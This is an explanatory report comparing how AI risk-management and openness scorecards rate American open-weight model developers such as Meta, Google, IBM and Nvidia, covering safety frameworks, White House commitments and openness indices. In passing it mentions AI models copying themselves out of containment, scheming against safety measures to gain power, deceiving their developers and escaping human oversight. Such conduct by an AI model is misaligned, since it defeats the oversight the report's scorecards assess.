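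Google's framework presents many measures only as things the company might do. For example, it lists measures that the response "may include" if a model crosses a misuse threshold. Google also said that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but didn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". SaferAI gave Google 10% for defining its risk tolerance in words, compared with 75% for Meta.

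Google made its framework less specific while SaferAI was rating it. Stelling and colleagues compared version 2.0 with version 3.0, which came out in September 2025, and found these changes among others:

- Version 2.0 promised that Google "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough. In version 3.0 Google "may" update it if monitoring makes that necessary.
- A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give an example, twice the rate of progress in 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates".
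- Google removed the names of three internal councils that review risks and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".
- A new passage lets Google take account of how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

Google's internal practices may have changed little, and it may have had good reasons for some of the edits, but it published no explanation with them, so outsiders can't tell. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, which was arguably a bigger retreat, but it explained its reasons at length.

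The missing councils lowered Google's scores. In July 2025, Google scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk and 16% for governance overall. Its governance score is now 11%, lower than every other company's except Magic's and Cohere's.

Google's 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards keep working is the highest of the twelve and is hard to reconcile with the other scores. The supporting quotation is the "may be updated" sentence. Stelling and colleagues say the new wording lowered the score, but 75% still looks generous under their rule about vague language.

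### Nvidia: good habits, few limits

Nvidia scored 23% for governance, above the median and higher than Meta or Google. Most of its strengths are in the daily work of its staff. It got 75% each for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, making attention to risk part of the work of engineers and product managers, and keeping a repository of hazards. No company scored higher on any of the three. Nvidia also interviews its engineering teams about early signs of trouble.

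Nvidia scored much lower on oversight at the top of the company, with 0% for an executive risk officer, a management risk committee and internal audit, and no more than 10% for board oversight.

NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, specifies who must approve a risky model. At the highest risk level, MR5, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment, and Nvidia suggests using its AI ethics committee. One level down, at MR4, the head of the business unit can approve it, and that manager may also be responsible for selling the product.

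Nvidia calculates risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. This is more mathematical than anything in Meta's framework, yet Nvidia scored only 11% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues noted that the formula does not seem to connect to any scenario of how harm would happen. A formula can rank risks, but the company still has to decide which result should stop a release.

Nvidia's low score may partly reflect a difference in purpose. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes Nvidia's as one of two that emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophe. Nvidia sells to makers of robots and cars, and the likely accidents with those products are smaller and more varied. SaferAI's criteria give little credit for covering such accidents.

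Nvidia knew about SaferAI's criteria, because a footnote in its framework cites SaferAI's method for rating companies. The framework still received a low rating.

### Criteria made for secret weights

SaferAI's criteria largely assume that a company keeps its weights and runs the model on its own servers. "Containment" means security that stops people from stealing a model or a model from copying itself elsewhere. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got the top score for containment thresholds, 90%, for a threshold under which a malicious person or organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. An open-weight developer gives up that protection when it releases a model. Stelling and colleagues discuss theft of weights in detail, but their results don't cover deliberate release.

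The containment criteria still have some use for open-weight developers, because a company has to protect a model's weights during training and testing to keep the choice of whether to release them. Meta got 75% for its containment thresholds partly because it promised to limit access to a model at its "critical" level to a small number of experts, which amounts to a promise not to publish such a model.

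Safeguards against misuse are a bigger problem. SaferAI's examples include input and output filters, user monitoring and customer identity checks. As with Llama Guard, people who download the weights can leave these out. Safety training stays in the weights, but they can weaken it by training the model further. OpenAI's 75% for its safeguard thresholds rests partly on monitoring use and restricting some abilities to approved users, and neither measure does much to prevent misuse of gpt-oss once people have downloaded it.

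Meta promised to stress-test its safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that the promise covers only "models that are not being considered for external release", which excludes open-weight models.

A more useful criterion for open-weight models is whether a company considers how other people might improve a model after its release. Microsoft got 50%, the joint highest score, for promising to test models again at least every six months to account for new techniques, including further training. Most companies got 10% or less. Even Microsoft's promise is of limited use for an open-weight model, because the company cannot withdraw the model after a bad result.

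The scores can still be accurate as ratings of frameworks. But a company could raise its score considerably with safeguards that protect only its closed models, and readers could not tell this from the total.

### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they are rating text, and that a company may do more or less than it writes down. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They respond that companies should publicly document the practices they rate, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable for holding companies to account, but it doesn't help much with estimating how dangerous a release is. They also mention that California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which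 may bring practice closer to the text.

The ratings also measure whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A company can score well for setting a clear threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an outside auditor who knows little about AI. Judging the quality of commitments would require internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform, and SaferAI has neither.

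The scores also involve judgement, particularly between 25% and 50%. SaferAI addresses this mainly by publishing a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers who disagree with a score can see the basis for it.

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then rated it, and G42 came third with 24%. The paper discloses this in two footnotes but offers no separate check of G42's scores. The effect on the American companies is small. Without G42, the median would still be 18%, and Meta would be third instead of fourth. The combined best score depends more on G42, because it includes several high marks that only G42 received. For having a management risk committee, for instance, G42 got 90% and the runner-up, Meta, got 25%.

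### From October 2024 to July 2026

On 2 October 2024, SaferAI published its first ratings, which graded six companies' risk management from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported on them for TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI rated Meta "very weak" and Google DeepMind "weak", and gave xAI a 0. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post on the method, reserves "strong" for grades above 4, and no company came near that.

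By July 2025 Meta had 22% and Google 20%. These ratings covered only the companies' frameworks, whereas in 2024 SaferAI looked at everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards (reports on individual models). SaferAI made the change partly because large companies publish much more than small ones. Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google, which had twice Meta's score in the previous round, but described the two rounds as the same analysis despite this important difference.

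Meta had also published its framework in the meantime, in February 2025, so its better score was at least partly earned. Campos told Semafor that writing plans down was a big step for many companies. But Google no longer got credit for its research under the new rules, and the published scores don't show how much of the reversal came from that change.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then, the framework versions behind the 21% and 20% ratings were out of date. Meta had published version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 7 April 2026, and Google had published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. The institute's own index uses SaferAI's indicators, but its panel does the grading.

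Meta's newer text deals more directly with open weights. For each model, Meta now sets out the planned form of deployment, with "open release" and "closed release" as separate options. It uses this plan to decide which risks to assess and whether the available safeguards are suitable. One test for the "critical" level is whether Meta can reduce a risk "in the proposed deployment context", which should be harder for weights that anyone can download. The framework also has a section on loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human oversight.

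Some old weaknesses seem to remain. The Future of Life Institute advised Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to set up audits of the framework, and SaferAI had marked the earlier text down on both points. Muse Spark Open came out six months after version 2, so Meta presumably judged it by the newer rules, and the 21% score is weak evidence about that decision.

### Why IBM has no rating

SaferAI does not score IBM, which has the highest score on the Stanford index. IBM did make the promise that led to most of these frameworks. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists IBM among the sixteen original signatories, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia joined later, as did a few others that the UK government's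 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists in its record of updates.

The signatories each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The framework should include thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. SaferAI rated the twelve companies that had published one.

IBM responded on 7 February 2025 with a post called *Trustworthy AI at scale*. IBM confirmed that it was a signatory and said its existing governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It described its ethics principles, its internal governance programme and a four-step guide to using Granite responsibly, which runs from preparing data to improving the model after feedback. The post gives no threshold for any severe risk and no condition under which IBM would hold back a model.

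METR seems to have become more critical of this document. In March 2025, METR (2025) listed IBM in a footnote among the companies that had published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. METR later wrote in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a safety framework for severe risks.

Stelling and colleagues do not explain IBM's absence. They name six signatories that failed to publish a framework, including Mistral but not IBM. They most likely saw IBM's post much as METR did, as a reply to the commitments that didn't contain a framework they could score.

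IBM might argue that it has less need of a safety framework, though it doesn't do so in its post. The Granite models on the Stanford and IBM lists have 8 billion weights or fewer and are less likely to help anyone build a weapon than a model the size of Muse Spark Open. IBM could have published a short framework explaining which dangerous abilities it tests for, why its models fall short of them and what it would do if a future Granite model reached them.

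## How do smaller trackers score the same companies?

IBM has no SaferAI rating, but it has been scored on an earlier set of promises. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the sixteen companies on public evidence that they were keeping these commitments. IBM scored 53.3%, below Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%) and Meta (66.7%) and just above Nvidia (50%).

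Some of the smaller trackers rate conduct, as this study does, and others rate how open the models are. The White House study was done only once, using evidence up to the end of 2024, and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one person, stopped in September 2025. Two of the openness indices are still active and were updated in the second half of 2026.

### Promises to the White House

The eight commitments are short and loosely worded, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. A company got a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the excerpt described. The scorers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis.

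The table shows points for the six signatories among the main American developers of open-weight models. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its dangers.

| Commitment | Available | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | IBM | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
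| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | **23** | **22** | **20** | **16** | **15** |

Some of these points were easy to get. Eight of the sixteen companies make no audio or image models, yet each got all four points for marking them. All sixteen also got a point for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

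IBM and Nvidia did well on public reporting, each scoring one point more than Meta. But neither got the point for reporting safety evaluations, which Meta, Google and OpenAI all got. IBM's marks are a little hard to reconcile, because it got a point for reporting adversarial tests of its model but none for red-teaming, which is adversarial testing. The red-teaming indicators are about biological, cyber and national security dangers, so IBM's tests may have covered milder dangers, as the tests in its later report to the Stanford index did.

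Meta said publicly that it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted those documents as public reporting, and required information beyond what a company had already made public for the sharing points. Meta still got three of the four sharing points, at least one of them seemingly because of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it joined in May 2024. The forum's six members, which did not include IBM or Nvidia, took the top six places in the study.

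Companies that signed the commitments earlier scored higher on average. The July 2023 group, which included Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 69%, while the September group, which included IBM and Nvidia, averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's ordinary business already resembled the commitments than that it benefited from the extra time.

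The scores involve more judgement than those of the Stanford index. Two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 marks, compared with 89.4% for the 2025 Stanford index, and much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got that point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The scorers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against the promise.

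The study is also not fully independent of the Stanford index. Its method follows the index's first edition, and two of its four authors, Klyman and Bommasani, were lead authors of the 2025 edition.

### Security for weights that anyone can download

Meta, IBM and Nvidia all scored 0% for securing model weights. The commitment may at first seem pointless for companies that let anyone download their weights.

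But the commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and every open-weight model is unreleased at first. Suppose Larchfield, the invented company from earlier, finishes training a model in March and plans to test it until June before deciding whether to publish. If someone copies the weights in April, Larchfield can no longer keep the model from spreading, whatever the tests find. It also loses the chance to add safety training before others have the model. Open-weight developers may also keep some models private permanently, as Google and OpenAI do with most of theirs.

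The three indicators cover whether a company stores weights in a secure environment, watches for threats from its own staff, and limits access to people who need it for their jobs. A company can do all three and still publish the weights later. Microsoft and OpenAI each got two points for describing a secure research environment and controls on access. Google got one point for limiting access.

As on other scorecards, a zero may mean only that a company published too little. The companies had promised to protect weights, but only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Publishing too much detail about how they protect the weights could also help someone steal them. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so a company can evidently publish something useful without revealing much.

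Meta's score was also out of date within two months, because Meta published the safety framework that SaferAI later rated. The framework's promise to limit access to "critical" models might have earned a point, but it was only a plan, and the scorers wanted evidence of what companies were doing.

Without the three indicators, Meta would rise to 74.1%, level with Microsoft. Google would score 81.5%, IBM 59.3% and Nvidia 55.6%. So the commitment explains why Meta ranks behind Microsoft, but it does little to explain why IBM and Nvidia trail the others.

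The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets all three points in the detailed table but is listed in the summary among the companies with none. Palantir's total also appears as both 36.7% and 47%, and the same three points account for that gap. The error doesn't affect any open-weight developer's score.

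Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring such commitments to what each company does, because the White House asked for better security around model weights even from companies that mostly don't develop models. Commitments for open-weight developers could cover how they protect a model before release and what they check before releasing its weights.

### AI Lab Watch and the Seoul tracker

AI Lab Watch was much harsher. On 13 July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 21%, Meta 5% and Microsoft 3%. Anthropic came first with 27% and OpenAI third with 17%. It did not rate IBM or Nvidia.

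Zach Stein-Perlman created the site and based its criteria on his worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The largest share of a company's score was for testing whether its models had dangerous abilities. Companies got little credit for testing their models for bias or reporting those models' limitations.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
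| Assessing dangerous capabilities | 27% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Helping safety research elsewhere | 14% | 56% | 28% | 15% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1% |

"Scheming" here means a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against safety measures to gain power. Almost no company scored much above zero in this category.

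Most of Meta's 5% comes from safety research, which contributed 3.9 of its 4.6 points before rounding. The assessment of its own models contributed about a quarter of a point. Meta got nothing for sharing information about risks, even though the White House study had given it five points out of seven for public reporting. Stein-Perlman wanted information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and extreme risks, whereas companies could earn points in the White House study by listing what their models were good for.

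Two of the categories fit open-weight models badly. The misuse category covers models that customers reach through a company's servers, and the extreme security category covers companies' preparations to protect their weights against the most capable government spies. Together they make up 24% of the score, but removing them would raise Meta only to about 6% and Google DeepMind to about 26%, so open weights are not the reason for Meta's low score.

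The order of the companies matters more than their exact scores. AI Lab Watch carried a warning that its scores and weights were "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that launched the 2025 version. The last update came in September 2025, when Stein-Perlman announced an end to work on the site but left open the possibility of returning or handing it to someone else. Meta's 5% score therefore does not cover its newer framework or its Muse models.

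The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a narrower tracker of whether companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the safety frameworks they promised. It is easier to check whether a document exists than whether a company is "protecting children", though deciding whether a reply like IBM's counts as a framework is harder.

### The European Open Source AI Index

The second kind of tracker rates how much of a model other people can get, inspect and reuse, rather than the company's conduct. The European Open Source AI Index, which a small team of academics and community members runs at Radboud University in the Netherlands, covers more than 120 systems whose makers call them open.

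The index marks each system as open, partly open or closed on a list of dimensions. European Open Source AI Index guidelines set out fourteen of them, in three groups:

- Availability covers the training data, the weights and the training code. Data and weights each count twice, once for the base model and once for the version that people use after further training.
- Documentation covers explanations of the code and hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet describing how the developer collected the data.
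- Access covers software packages, online access and licences. To count as fully open, a project needs licences approved by the Open Source Initiative for everything, including data and code.

The European Open Source AI Index currently shows only twelve criteria, leaving out packages and online access. The table gives positions on the index as of 27 August 2026, counted from the top.

| Family | Version on the index | Place | Newer model |
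|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Ai2) | OLMo 3 32B | 4 | OLMo 3.1 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 38 | Nemotron 3.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-120b | 61 | None |
| Granite (IBM) | Granite 4.0 Small | 71 | Granite 4.2 |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 3 27B | 83 | Gemma 4 |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | Muse Spark Open |

These rankings are approximate. The list doesn't show scores, and long stretches of it are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many systems are tied. Gemma and Llama 4 are probably about equal, but OLMo's lead over the other five is too large to be explained by how ties were sorted.

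Llama 4 scores well on little besides its model card and architecture description. Meta published no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet for it. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry, people must accept Meta's own licence and provide a good deal of personal information before they can inspect the weights. Meta described the sources of its initial training data only in general terms, gave no specifics about the data for later training, and released code only for running the model. Dingemanse (2024), who wrote the index's guide to its dimensions, made the same complaint about Llama 3.1 and described weights as a model's "most inscrutable element".

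Nvidia did better because it published the data and code that it used for further training. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama Nemotron* entry covers a model that Nvidia built on Meta's Llama 3.3, so Nvidia also lost marks for data and a licence that Meta controls. The index also faults the model card for having no information on architecture or training, but it mistakenly links to the card for NexusRaven, another company's model.

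OpenAI and IBM score close together on the European Open Source AI Index for different reasons. The *GPT OSS* entry has nothing under training data or training code, but OpenAI gets credit for the open licence on its weights and for a detailed model card, which also serves as the evidence on hardware and as the preprint. For *Granite*, the reviewers recorded that IBM used a mix of public and internal data, and they listed its paper as forthcoming. They found no training code, although IBM had won the Stanford index's point for code with Granite 3.3. Either IBM published less for the newer model or the reviewers missed something.

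Google's place in the European Open Source AI Index is the most clearly out of date. The index's *Gemma* entry marks Gemma 3 down for restricted downloads, missing data details and Google's own licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, which removes the licence objection. IBM released the small Granite model described on Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B* page only two days before the index's August update.

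The list also shows how much openness varies within a company. Meta's speech recognition system and its small MobileLLM rank 16th and 17th, about seventy places above Llama 4. OpenAI's speech model Whisper is 20th and Google's older T5 is 21st. Companies seem more willing to publish everything about research models than about the ones that compete with their main products.

### Classes instead of scores

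The Model Openness Framework avoids ranking models by number. White and colleagues, a group that included Le Hors (2024) of IBM, designed it partly because some developers called their models "open source" while using restrictive licences. A model belongs to one of three classes:

- Open Model, the lowest, requires the final weights with documents such as a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card.
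- Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data.
- Open Science adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper, and copies of the weights from different stages of training.

Each part must have a suitable open licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports the argument that classes are better than a calculated score because they show a developer what to publish next. A total can hide this, since two models with 60 points might be missing completely different parts, and one of them might be missing the weights.

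Under these rules, gpt-oss can't rise above the lowest class without its training code. The same applies to Granite 4.0 if the European index is right that IBM published no training code. Llama 4 should not qualify for any class, because Meta's licence isn't open. OLMo is the most likely candidate for the top class among the American families.

Developers classify their own models. LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that supports open AI projects, released an online tool that assigns a class based on the components and licences a developer enters. This makes the framework easy to apply, but unlike the other indices, it has no outside reviewer.

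### Artificial Analysis and its eighteen points

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, has the most up-to-date openness scores. It launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025) and has since added models released as recently as October 2026.

Artificial Analysis awards up to three points for each of six criteria in its index. It marks the data for initial training and for later training separately, then averages the two marks. To get the final score, it divides the total by 18 and multiplies by 100. The table reconstructs three scores from the Artificial Analysis scoring guide and the component scores on its leaderboard.

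| Component | OLMo 3 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for weights | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Access to data | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Licence for data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Description of methods | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training code | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total out of 18** | **16** | **15** | **12** |
| **Score out of 100** | **89** | **83** | **67** |

On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of early December 2026, OLMo shared the top score with several other models, including Switzerland's Apertus. It missed a perfect score only because people who reuse its data must credit the source. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came next. It scored 16 points higher than Nemotron Nano because it had a freer licence and fuller training code, though Nvidia still held back some of its data.

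The other four families are outside the top fifteen. Under the guide, gpt-oss-120b gets all six points for weights and licence and none for data, so it scores at least 33, plus a little more for whatever OpenAI disclosed about its methods. Gemma 4 and Granite 4.2 also have Apache 2.0 licences, so they should get the same six points. Llama 4 gets four because Meta's licence requires attribution. For comparison, OpenAI's closed o3, which represented the company on the Stanford index, scored 6 out of 100.

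### No points for risk documents

None of the three openness indices has a separate item for risk. The European index calls for a model card that describes "evaluation", and the Model Openness Framework requires evaluation results, but math benchmark scores could satisfy either. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* awards no points for evaluations of any kind. Larchfield, with its two-page blog post and alarming pathogen answers, would get six of that index's eighteen points for putting the weights online under Apache 2.0, and publishing the engineer's notes would add none.

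A developer can lose points for trying to limit harm. Dingemanse notes that the licences for BLOOMZ and Llama 3.1 aim to restrict harmful uses, and neither is an approved open-source licence. These restrictions offer weak protection once the weights are released, because people with bad intentions can ignore them. But an index that rewards developers for removing them shouldn't also be used to measure how careful those developers are. Artificial Analysis doesn't claim that its scores measure this, and it acknowledges that safety can be a good reason to withhold information.

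*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 prominent language models released between 2019 and 2023 and included the code and data for safety evaluations among the parts a developer could publish. Developers often released weights and the code to run them but mostly kept the safety evaluations closed.

The openness indices reward some things that help outsiders study risk. For example, a biologist can search OLMo's training data for documents on dangerous pathogens and see what the model could have learned.

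## Which American open-weight models does no scorecard rate?

The current editions of the Stanford index, the FLI index and SaferAI's ratings contain no score for Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron, Microsoft's Phi or Ai2's OLMo. They also contain none for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which came out after all three. Of the seven main American developers, only Meta and IBM have a Stanford score for an open-weight model, and both have released newer models.

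The openness indices cover most of these model families but not their risk documents, so there is no score for how well Google documents the dangers of Gemma. These gaps exist because scorecards use different rules to choose companies and models.

### One flagship per company

The Stanford team looks for companies with prominent models and tries to include a mix of business types, countries and kinds of model. For 2025 it left out developers that released nothing that year. It also leaves out non-profit and academic developers because, Wan and colleagues write, their practices "naturally differ" from those of for-profit companies.

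That rule excludes Ai2, although the paper doesn't name it. The rule makes some sense, since a non-profit would have little to say about its largest business customers or government contracts. But it also removes a useful comparison, because Ai2 publishes its training data, while the thirteen companies averaged only 15% for transparency about the properties of theirs.

Companies chose their flagships in consultation with the team, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Google's flagship was Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's was o3, both closed models. OpenAI could not have chosen gpt-oss, which came out after the May 2025 cut-off. Google had an open model, Gemma 3, and mentioned it when the questionnaire asked about open weights. In Stanford CRFM's report on Google, the scorers gave no point for that answer because the question was about Gemini. Google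 also got no point for mentioning ShieldGemma, an open model that checks text against safety policies.

### The companies that declined

Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 Stanford index, though Microsoft had taken part in 2024. Apple, Adobe, Cohere, Baidu and 01.AI also declined, and Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply. Wan and colleagues count ten companies that stayed out but name only these nine. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 sent in a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

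Wan and colleagues give three of the reasons they heard, without saying which company offered which:

- One company said it does not see itself as an AI developer.
- One said that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses.
- One said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

The second reason is hard to accept because the top three companies on the index all sell mainly to other businesses. The third is easier to believe because the answers often have to come from several departments.

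The team still scored six companies that sent no report: Anthropic and xAI because their models were among the most advanced, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models. It did not add Nvidia or Microsoft for any of these reasons. A company that declines is therefore scored only if the team thinks the index would look incomplete without it.

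The team could have scored Nvidia from public documents, but the score would probably have been too low in places. In the upstream domain, which covers data and computing power, 59% of the indicators were credited only to companies that wrote their own reports. The figure was 17% in the model domain, which includes risks and safeguards. An outside scorer would therefore score Nvidia much more accurately on risk disclosure than on spending or staff.

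### Leaderboards and frameworks

The Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. For the July 2026 edition, it used the 11 April rankings from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

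The companies added under these rules are not American. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covers seven companies. Its December edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), adds Alibaba Cloud, and the July 2026 edition adds Mistral, which came last. IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft are in none of the three.

IBM's omission is understandable because it makes mostly small models that were never likely to rank near the top. Nvidia's is less obvious. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights that, according to Nvidia, is as accurate as other leading open models and produces text five times as fast. But Nvidia published that report in June, after the institute had consulted the rankings. The institute plans to cover more companies as the field changes.

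SaferAI rates only companies that have published a safety framework, which rules out IBM and Ai2. It rates those frameworks rather than individual models, so Google's 20% applies equally to Gemini and Gemma. Of the three scorecards, only SaferAI's currently includes Nvidia and Microsoft. However, readers can learn little from Nvidia's rating about when the company would hold back a Nemotron model. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's, Meta's and Google's, but not in Nvidia's.

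The table puts the selection rules together. It includes two smaller developers, Arcee and Hugging Face.

| Developer and open models | Stanford index (December 2025) | FLI index (2025 and 2026) | SaferAI (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama, Muse) | Open model, Llama 4 | Open model, Llama 4, in 2025; no open Muse model yet | Framework only |
| IBM (Granite) | Open model, Granite 3.3 | Not rated | Not rated |
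| Google (Gemma) | Closed model, Gemini 2.5 | Closed models | Framework only |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Closed model, o3 | Closed models | Framework only |
| Nvidia (Nemotron) | Not rated; declined | Not rated | Framework only |
| Microsoft (Phi) | Not rated; declined | Not rated | Framework only |
| Ai2 (OLMo) | Not rated; non-profit | Not rated | Not rated |
| Arcee (Trinity) | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
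| Hugging Face (SmolLM) | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

The FLI column shows the kind of flagship model each company had, because the institute's grades for risk assessment and safety benchmark performance focus on flagships. Its panel also grades company-wide matters, such as whistleblower protection, which apply whatever a company releases. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, before Meta released Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open.

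Hugging Face was among the better performers on the first Stanford index in 2023 but is missing from the latest one. Arcee has published the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which would give scorers some documentation to assess.

### Marking Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

The next table illustrates how two unrated models, Gemma 4 31B (the largest Gemma 4 model) and Nemotron 3 Ultra, might score on eight of the Stanford indicators. Only the Gemini marks are official, and the Stanford team might well disagree with some of the others.

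| Indicator | What earns the point | Gemini 2.5 (official) | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic properties | Input, output, size, components and architecture | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Detailed architecture | Enough detail for an outsider to build the same design | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open weights | Weights that the public can download free | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Data size | Amount of training data, to one significant figure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
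| List of risks | All the risks the developer considered | 1 | 1 | – |
| Risk tests | Numerical results for most of the listed risks | 0 | 0 | – |
| Outside testers | Who tested the model before release and on what terms, or a statement that nobody did | 0 | 0 | – |
| Effect of safeguards | Results on risk before and after safety training | 0 | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **1 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 4** |

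The Gemma marks are based on the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. Gemma's zeros are provisional because Google may have published the missing information elsewhere, for instance in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Google would also have had a chance to dispute its draft marks. The Nvidia column is blank for risks and safeguards because giving a zero there would require searching all of Nvidia's documents.

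Google told the Stanford team what kinds of input Gemini 2.5 accepts and described its architecture in general terms, but withheld the model's size. The Gemma card gives the size of the Gemma model (30.7 billion weights), its number of layers (60) and the size of the part that processes images (about 550 million weights).

The card also explains how to load the model with a public software library, which should be enough for the architecture point, since it is hard to publish a model that others can run while keeping its design secret. The 2025 results support this reading. Wan and colleagues report that five companies earned the point, and their other figures show that these must have been the five with open-weight flagships.

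Nvidia earns the same three points. It also earns the point for data size, because it reports training Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens of text. Six months earlier, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia had promised to release the weights for the whole family, more than 10 trillion tokens of data and the training recipes. For Ultra, it reports releasing the training data and several versions of the weights. The Gemma card lists the main kinds of data, such as web pages, code and images, but gives no amounts.

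Google got its one official point for Risks by listing six kinds of harmful content and four severe dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that deceive their developers. The Gemma card lists five of the six kinds of content and none of the four severe dangers, though it says that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. A mark of 1 for Gemma 4 is therefore generous. A stricter scorer could refuse it because the card introduces its list with "including", which leaves open whether there were other risks.

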